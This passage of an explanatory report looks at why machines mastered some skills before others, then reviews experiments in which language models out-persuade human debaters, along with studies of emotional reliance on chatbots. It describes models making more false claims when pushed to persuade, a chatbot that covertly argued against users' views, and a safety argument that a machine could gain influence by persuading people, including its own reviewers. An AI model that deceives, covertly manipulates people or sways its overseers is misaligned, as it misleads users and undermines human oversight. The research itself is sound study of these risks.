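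The data rule has a deeper problem, because scarce data can't be the only reason robots are worse than children at handling objects. A child learns to pick up unfamiliar toys within about a year, including sleep, while 31 years of recordings have not given robots the same ease. Robots also learn much less from each hour than children do, and Erdil's version of the evolutionary explanation is most useful for explaining this difference. If people inherited an excellent method for learning to use their hands, engineers who lack that method need far more data to get the same result. Engineers had enough data to make up for the lack of an inherited method in language, but they did not have enough for touch.

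### What someone can check

For some tasks, machines can produce their own data. A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn from who wins, without any recorded human games. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this point in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI on it. A task is most verifiable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, and the result of the check closely tracks quality and shows which of two attempts is better.

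These conditions hold for a puzzle such as fitting eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger one, but not for Wei's example of a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose that diet in a moment, but testing it would take years. Developers can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of software tests. Wei thinks fast checking is why progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical world.

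Karpathy (2025) argues in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether a programmer could specify every step, as in bookkeeping. He argues that the best predictor now is whether a machine can practise the task, which means starting again, making many attempts, and getting an automatic score for each. For other tasks, developers have to hope that skills carry over from those a machine can practise, or use weaker methods such as imitation.

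Wei's distinction explains why arithmetic came first. He notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Machines could still master addition early because programmers could write down its rules.

Slow practice is also part of the reason robots have trouble with laundry. Anyone can see whether a towel is folded, but each attempt takes minutes, and somebody has to crumple the towel before the robot can try again. A language model can attempt a thousand proofs in that time.

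Comforting people seems to be an exception to the rule. No program can check whether a widow feels better, and she may not know herself until weeks later. Models first learned to comfort people by imitating text, the method Karpathy calls weaker. Developers then found a substitute for a proper check. They show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a second network. This network gives each reply a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). A reply that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. The second network can then score millions of replies without a person reading them.

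Raters can easily check whether a reply seems comforting, but their scores reflect what they liked within a minute or two. The verifiability rule therefore predicts that machines will get good at writing replies that people rate highly before they get good at providing lasting relief. The evidence so far fits this prediction. Chatbots win most rating studies, but one chatbot reduced students' loneliness no more than writing a daily sentence in a journal did. The rule still gets the order wrong if "empathic writing" means replies that strangers find empathic, because models had already learned much of that by imitation before anyone scored their replies.

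### What a mistake costs

A clumsy sentence is easier to fix than a broken glass. Suppose a person does a task at a cost of w, a machine's attempt costs c, and a failure costs L in total, including any work to put it right. The machine is worth using if c + (1 − p)L is less than w, where p is its chance of success, so p must be above 1 − (w − c)/L.

The prices in these two examples are invented but plausible. A condolence letter takes $5 worth of a person's time to write. A machine can draft one for one cent, but a bad draft brings the total to $5.50, because the person has to read it and then write the letter anyway. The machine is worth using if at least about 9% of its drafts are usable. Putting away a wine glass takes 10 cents' worth of a person's time, and a robot can do it for 4 cents. If a broken glass costs $6, the robot must succeed more than 99% of the time to be worth using.

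High reliability takes a long time to achieve. Karpathy, who once led the development of Tesla's self-driving software, called the work a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much effort as raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

Tolerance can also mean how large an error a machine can make before anything goes wrong. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) uses this to explain why companies already sell robots that navigate, while most robots that handle objects remain in the laboratory. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but the same error would make it fail to pick up a glass.

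By this measure, though, folding towels should have been easy for robots. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson's estimate that robots work to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is precise enough for folding, and a badly folded towel does no damage. Driving requires less precision than picking up a glass, but its worst mistakes kill people, yet machines mastered it before folding mixed laundry.

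The cost of equipment explains this better than the consequences of mistakes. Rivière and Denain give prices of $20,000 for one household humanoid and $130,000 for another. A robot that saves a family three hours a week saves 780 hours over five years, so the cheaper one costs about $26 per hour saved and the more expensive one about $167, before repairs. In a commercial laundry, a $130,000 robot working 20 hours a day would cost less than $4 an hour over the same five years. A robotaxi can also replace a paid driver for most of the day.

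Folding robots were first used in commercial laundry. Rivière and Denain report that robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, with 99% accepted. On napkins, they worked at about 60% of human speed. In homes, robots must fold a wider variety of items, and another company's robots managed 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans.

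### Five abilities and four rules

The table ranks five abilities by when machines reached the level of an ordinary adult, from first (1) to last (5). For theorem proving, that level means school exercises, which programs could do in logic and geometry by the late 1950s. A range such as 3–4 marks a tie.

| | Arithmetic | Theorem proving | Empathic writing | Driving | Folding laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
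| What happened | 1 (about 1950) | 2 (late 1950s) | 3–4 (by 2024) | 3–4 (by 2025, in mapped cities) | 5 (not yet for mixed clothes) |
| Age rule | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5 | 3–4 |
| Data rule | No prediction | No prediction | First of the three | Second of the three | Last of the three |
| Verifiability rule | 1–2 | 1–2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Error rule | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The age rule places driving last because sight and movement are older than grasping hands. It places the two oldest successes of computing correctly, but it wrongly puts laundry before driving and level with writing a letter, which machines learned years earlier. The verifiability rule reverses the order of the last three tasks. A glance is enough to check a towel, a car has to cover millions of miles before its rate of serious crashes means much, and whether a letter comforts its reader is hardest to check. The error rule puts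 the letter first because a small flaw in it rarely matters, while one wrong digit ruins a sum, but machines could do sums some seventy years before they could write the letter.

The data rule fits best, but only because it makes no prediction about arithmetic and early proofs, which needed no examples. It also benefits from hindsight, since once machines have learned something, anyone can find that the data existed. Five abilities are too few to settle which rule is right, and a different standard would change the scores. If theorem proving had to meet the standard of a research mathematician, it would move to 2026, after both the letter and driving. That would count against the age and verifiability rules, which put proofs near the front under any standard.

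The four rules conflict less than the table suggests, because they concern different stages of building a machine. Before machines could learn well, their abilities depended mainly on whether a programmer could specify the steps, a factor that none of the four rules covers. Learning machines then got a good start on tasks for which recorded data existed. Where results were easy to check, machines could go beyond the human examples, as they have in mathematics but not yet in legal argument. The consequences of errors and the price of equipment determined how reliable a machine had to be and whether anyone would pay to make it that reliable. Evolutionary age mainly helps explain why people can learn physical skills from so little practice.

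Claim (b) is that machines mastered social interaction before the other peaks. Their early success in writing is weak evidence about the rest of social interaction, because people had recorded many kind letters but far less of how they interact in person. They had recorded almost nothing that links a pause or a glance to how a friendship went afterwards.

### What each rule predicts next

Under Erdil's version of the age rule, models should take over the remote parts of senior management before robots replace plumbers, mechanics or surgeons. The rule would be weakened if a robot could repair pipes in unfamiliar houses as well as a professional while models still managed people badly. It would also be weakened if people were found to differ as widely in evolutionarily old physical skills as in mathematics, using a fair scale for both.

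If the data rule is right, plugs and keys will become easy once someone has recorded touch in bulk, and skills close to those of working robots will come next. Goldberg's examples are merging onto a highway after city driving and stacking packages after sorting them. A robot that was trained only on video and could light a match in seven seconds would be evidence against Brooks's version of the rule. Early evidence suggests that touch matters less than he thinks. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that turned a key in a lock without any force sensing, though it took about five times as long as a person and showed no sign of being able to manage other locks. If companies collected thousands of years of touch data and their robots still crushed eggs, the whole rule would look doubtful.

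Wei predicted in 2025 that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five of his conditions. The word "solvable" makes this hard to refute, because anyone can call a problem unsolvable if AI hasn't solved it. Comparing similar tasks would be a better test. The verifiability rule predicts that models will match professionals at calculating a complicated tax bill before they match them at arguing a case in court, and the opposite result would count against it. It would also be telling if a model trained only on people's immediate ratings still helped the bereaved over several months as much as a good friend would.

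If the order depends mostly on errors and equipment, robots should spread from commercial laundries and warehouses to hotels, and only later to family homes, and they should handle towels well before wine glasses. If a cheap household robot could wash crystal safely around a toddler while hotels still paid people to fold sheets, that would count against this explanation.

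## Persuasion: whether machines now change minds better than people

It is easier to measure whether an argument has changed someone's mind than whether a letter has comforted them, because you can ask for their opinion before and after. Researchers can therefore test machines against people at persuasion. In studies published in 2026, language models were more persuasive than debating champions and professional fundraisers, at least in text.

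### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. This definition includes lies as well as good arguments. In a narrower sense, persuasion means giving the listener reasons she would still accept if she knew whether they were true and why the speaker chose them. This excludes deception, which gives her false reasons, and manipulation, which bypasses her judgement, for example by playing on guilt, and may not involve any false statements.

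Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to win votes for a tax that pays for buses. If it tells Ruth, truthfully, that her route will close without the tax, it persuades her. If the route would stay open anyway and the chatbot says it will close, it deceives her. If it keeps mentioning her late mother, who rode that bus, until voting no feels like a betrayal, it manipulates her. The case is harder if the chatbot sends forty true facts in ten minutes and Ruth gives in because it seems so well informed, since she has heard good reasons but was moved by how many there were.

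Psychologists draw a related distinction between a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, and a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. The two distinctions don't coincide, because a careful listener can weigh a false argument, and trusting an expert is often sensible. The experiments mostly measure how far opinions moved, so their results can include all three kinds of influence. Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the ideal of changing minds by the better argument requires reliable information about many positions.

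### Why the order matters for safety

If machines learn to persuade before they learn to move around a house, that affects how they could gain influence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that can't handle objects or cope with unfamiliar places needs people to do most physical things for it.
2. What people do depends largely on what they believe and want, and conversation can change both.
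3. Machines change people's minds better than other people do.
4. Until robots improve, therefore, a machine's main route to influence runs through human beliefs and choices.

The argument applies whether the machine pursues its own aims or those of whoever controls it. Its conclusion is a little too strong, because a language model with access to a bank account or a factory's control system can act without persuading anyone. But people usually grant that access, and a machine might persuade the reviewers who check it. The experiments mainly test the third premise. They also bear on the second, though an opinion given in a survey is only weak evidence of what someone will do.

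### From a draw to a clear lead

For years, machines and people were about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants and found no overall difference. Hölbling and colleagues found the same for language models in seven studies with 17,422 participants, where the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations. But their search for studies ended in May 2025, and results varied widely across the studies, which ranged from single messages by GPT-3 to whole conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

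In one of those studies, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people spend ten minutes debating another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in about 64% (1.81/2.81) of the comparisons that were not ties. Without the information, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the information than without it. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions only right after the debate, so they could not tell how long the change lasted.

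These human debaters had no financial reason to win. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid people to persuade. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a paid human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

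| | Followed Claude | Followed a paid human |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers, partly because people followed almost any advice towards the right one. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had a significant advantage over people only when arguing for wrong answers. Claude led by about 13 points on the first question, but its lead shrank by about a point with each further question. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later advice 61% of the time instead of 73%, but there was no such drop for human persuaders.

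The human persuaders in these studies were ordinary online workers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger ones for a series of experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three experiments, each listener rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or one of several leading models, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the effects are measured relative to that group.

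| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
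| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best performers could win £1,000. The coaching tool showed the debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written. After using it, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders. The best reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

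In a fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per listener and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The contests were slightly unfair to the people, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. All the conversations were between strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor. The conversations also left out voice and facial expression. Within those limits, machines have met a higher standard in persuasion than in any other part of social interaction, while no robot cleans an unfamiliar home as well as a professional cleaner.

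### What makes a model persuasive

The most detailed evidence on the causes comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. By varying the models and their instructions, they could separate several possible causes.

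| Change to the model | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably about the same size | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, on open models | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, on leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The most successful training for persuasion resembled the training that makes replies comforting. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the second picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the previous summer's version of GPT-4o.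 A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive model, even if large developers limit theirs.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them state more facts. Across instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of opinion change. The 2026 contests provide more direct evidence that stating more facts makes the AI more persuasive. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

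This test changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. But across all the human and machine groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and within conversations the number of claims predicted it better than the number of words did.

Information about the listener had a surprisingly small effect, given how much it helped GPT-4 in the debates. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. One possible reason for the difference is that Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Knowing the listener may help most when there is room for only a few arguments, since a model that can make 37 claims is likely to include a good one anyway.

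The machine's advantage therefore seems to come more from speed and memory, which Moravec put in the lowlands of his landscape, than from reading people. Even the slowed-down AI did as well as the coached debaters. But winning by supplying more facts does not show that a machine can tell when a listener is embarrassed or needs a pause.

### Whether the persuasive versions were less accurate

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to about 30%.

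The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade significantly better. It is more likely that the false claims appeared because a model that has to supply many facts runs out of good ones. In the 2026 contests, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

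Listeners were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

These results make it difficult to say how much of the measured effect is persuasion in the narrow sense. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims work better, but they can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the claims are true, the first two would give the listener reasons she could endorse, while the third is closer to wearing her down.

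### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

Facts are less useful for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some of them talked to a model that encouraged them to sign a real petition. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second experiment, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points over a control group.

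The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, the instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at producing signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for the most successful instruction, which let the model combine all the techniques, such as helping people plan when and how to act.

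Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This supports the second premise of the safety argument in that machines can move people to act, but weakens it in that the actions so far have mainly been small ones people already favoured. A signature or a few pence is much easier to obtain than a risky favour or a large payment.

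### From points to people

An effect of 12 points doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. It means that the average rating rose by 12 on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose, for simplicity, that everybody has the conversation and moves up by exactly the same amount, and that anyone above 50 supports the policy. After a 12-point shift, the people who change sides are those who started between 38 and 50. How many there are depends on how opinions are spread:

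| Opinions before the conversation | Change sides after a 12-point shift | Change sides after a 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 12% | 2% |
| Bell curve around 50, standard deviation 25 | 18% | 3% |
| Two equal camps around 15 and 85, standard deviation 10 | About 0.5% | Almost nobody |

If opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, a 12-point shift is 0.48 standard deviations. About 68% of the curve lies below a point that far above its centre, and 50% lies below the centre, so the shift moves about 18% of people across 50. If opinions are split into two camps, hardly anyone starts close enough to 50 to cross it. The same average shift can therefore swing a referendum on an unfamiliar policy and leave a bitter election almost unchanged.

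In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The American experiment had 2,306 participants and took place before the 2024 presidential election. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris AI moved almost four points towards her, according to Smithsonian magazine, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump AI moved more than two points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points.

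According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, switched their vote. The study measured how respondents said they would vote that day, not how they actually voted, and it included no human persuaders. Campaigns could still find such effects attractive, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

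The example's most important assumption is that everybody has the conversation. If only one voter in fifty does, the 18% in the table becomes less than 0.4% of the electorate.

### What happens when the audience can leave

Almost all of these participants were paid to talk with a persuader, while real audiences can leave whenever they like. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some of the voters to a version that, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening, quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The rest kept an ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them had one openly persuasive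 conversation about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1, though the hidden persuasion's true effect could easily be zero.

Part of the reason was that the subject seldom came up. The hidden persuader raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Even among people who encountered the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about the policy, compared with 212 in the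 open conversation.

Users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would probably lose more of them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot correcting misconceptions about economics was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

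The objection therefore largely holds for unwanted persuasion in everyday use, although even here researchers paid people to keep using the chatbot. It is weaker when users raise the subject themselves. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured social media in some of the conversations. Compared with a balanced version, the favourable one moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is in a similar position. Such requests made up only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, but on a widely used service that could still involve many people.

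### Whether the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect disappears within months. In the 2025 experiments on British issues, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Among American voters, Rand put the figure at about a third. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again five to ten months after the contests, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's advantage in raising donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

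The fading of persuasion protects people less when they only have to act once. A donor who later regrets a gift has still given the money, and a vote cast the day after a conversation still counts. The evidence so far suggests that repetition does little to renew the effect. In the stealth experiment, users with more openings for the subject heard more than twice as many arguments but did not change their minds more, and Claude became less convincing during a ten-question quiz. Nobody in these experiments was attached to the machine, and attachment could make its influence last longer.

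### Opposing persuaders and false beliefs

If both sides of a dispute have equally persuasive machines, their efforts could cancel out, as advertising by rival campaigns often does. None of these experiments had two opposing AIs argue with the same person, so the size of any cancellation is unknown. Cancellation would require both sides to reach the same people, but a swindler's victim, or an official who takes advice from one system, may never hear from an opposing one. It would also require models that argue equally well for either side. The models in the election experiments did not always do this, since Lin and colleagues found that they made more inaccurate claims when arguing for candidates on the right.

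Even if campaigns were perfectly balanced, the companies that supply the models would still have power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could tilt a contest by choosing which positions its models will argue for. The argument that opposing campaigns cancel each other out is therefore most convincing for a public election with several competing suppliers, and least convincing for private decisions.

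Persuasive machines also do good when they correct false beliefs. In nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger shift than the open conversation about basic income produced. This is evidence that people who hold such beliefs can be reasoned with. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one.

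But other trials have found that models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. In the quiz experiment, people who took the quiz alone got 70% right, compared with 82% when Claude argued for the correct answers and 55% when it argued for wrong ones. In both cases, Claude changed people's scores more than the paid human persuaders did.

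## Emotional reliance on machines that comfort well

In the persuasion experiments, most people argued with a machine they had just encountered. Many other people return to the same chatbot for months because its replies comfort them. Some come to rely on it emotionally, meaning they depend on it for comfort or company enough to affect their wellbeing, their choices or their relationships with other people.

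### From use to displacement

Reliance can develop in stages, and a widow might go through all of them with one chatbot:

- Use: she can't sleep, so she asks it at two in the morning how to answer the condolence letters.
- Attachment: she grows fond of it and is sad when the company changes its voice.
- Dependence: she can't get through an evening without it, and has tried to stop.
- Displacement: she skips Sunday lunch with her sister because she has already told the chatbot about her week.

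Use is the easiest of these to measure, because companies keep logs and people can say roughly how often they turn to a chatbot. Researchers measure attachment with questionnaires, and sometimes by watching what people do when they are about to lose access. Users also describe their attachment. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one complains to an AI companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you".

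Questionnaires can also measure dependence, but researchers have not agreed on where strong attachment ends and a disorder begins. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no proof of a distinct behavioural addiction. Displacement is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe how often the widow would have seen her sister without the chatbot. A trial can estimate the average effect on a group, but not the effect on her.

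### How many people turn to AI for support

A third of adults in a sample chosen to match the UK census had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, according to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used products designed for companionship.

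Teenagers use companion products much more. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Far fewer sought emotional or mental health support from one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) gives a figure of 12% of 1,060 teenagers.

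Strong attachment seems to be rare, but chatbots have so many users that even a small share is a lot of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

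In the trial, people who spoke with a chatbot in either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time each day, but this advantage faded with longer use. Across the groups, participants became slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season might explain both changes.

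In the best-known result, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But Fang and colleagues let participants decide how long to talk, and average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. Someone whose marriage broke up in the second week might have talked for longer and become lonelier without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

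A companion study of ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to check more than three million conversations for emotional signs, such as users seeking support or the model calling them by a pet name. It compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of people who used it. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In 4,076 survey replies, only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend.

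In the study of ordinary use, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use voice, they did not become more dependent than people who typed for as long. Part of the difference in ordinary use may therefore come from who chooses to talk aloud to a chatbot, or from what people prefer to say aloud. The comparison is only suggestive, because having an emotional conversation is different from being dependent.

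### When the model seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model's friendliness makes users attached to it. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that separates warm, self-revealing replies from formal ones. They added this direction, multiplied by a number λ, to the model's activity. At λ = 0 the model was unchanged. At λ = 1 its replies included jokes, claims of feelings and talk about itself, and at λ = −1 they were cold and formal.

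The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five values of λ and to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the friendly settings (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0).

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
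| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |

The friendly models became less appealing with time, and their lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, especially in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model.

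Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, which can be an early sign of dependence. They found it in 23% of participants, which is close to what chance alone would produce. People's ratings fluctuate, and if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, about a quarter of people would show this combination.

The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a friendly model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, an increase of 4.3 percentage points. For friendly models combined with emotional topics, the increase was one person in 11, or about 9 points.

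The friendly models had no measurable effect on emotional health, and the estimate is precise enough that a benefit or harm of more than about 0.05 standard deviations is unlikely. People who discussed their feelings ended up slightly worse off (by 0.06) than people who discussed policy. The participants came from the general population and used the model for only a few minutes a day, so these results could miss serious effects on a small group of vulnerable or heavy users.

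Attachment was strongest at a moderate friendliness setting (λ = 0.5), and the friendliest model put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on this scale, and that models had been getting friendlier since 2023. If that trend continued, ordinary chatbots would move closer to the setting that creates the most attachment.

### Are chatbots making people lonely?

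Lonely people have more reason to use an AI companion, and this alone can make companions look harmful. Suppose that a fifth of adults are lonely, that half of them and a tenth of other adults use a companion, and that using one has no effect on loneliness. Lonely users are then 10% of all adults and other users 8%, so about 56% of users are lonely, compared with about 12% of non-users. A survey would find that users were more than four times as likely as non-users to be lonely.

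Following people over time helps researchers see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a page from an app company, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and people who were lonelier tended to use them more. Loneliness and chatbot use could plausibly reinforce each other, but a divorce or an illness could still cause both.

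Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start usually still did, and continued intensive use was associated with lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this link mainly to spending less time with other people.

Their figures support that conclusion only weakly. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and one standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the link between chatbot use and wellbeing through human contact, which is only about 0.02. The link that remained after accounting for human contact was larger, at 0.06, but not statistically significant. The researchers also measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing in the same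 follow-up survey, so low wellbeing could have led people to spend less time with others and more with a chatbot.

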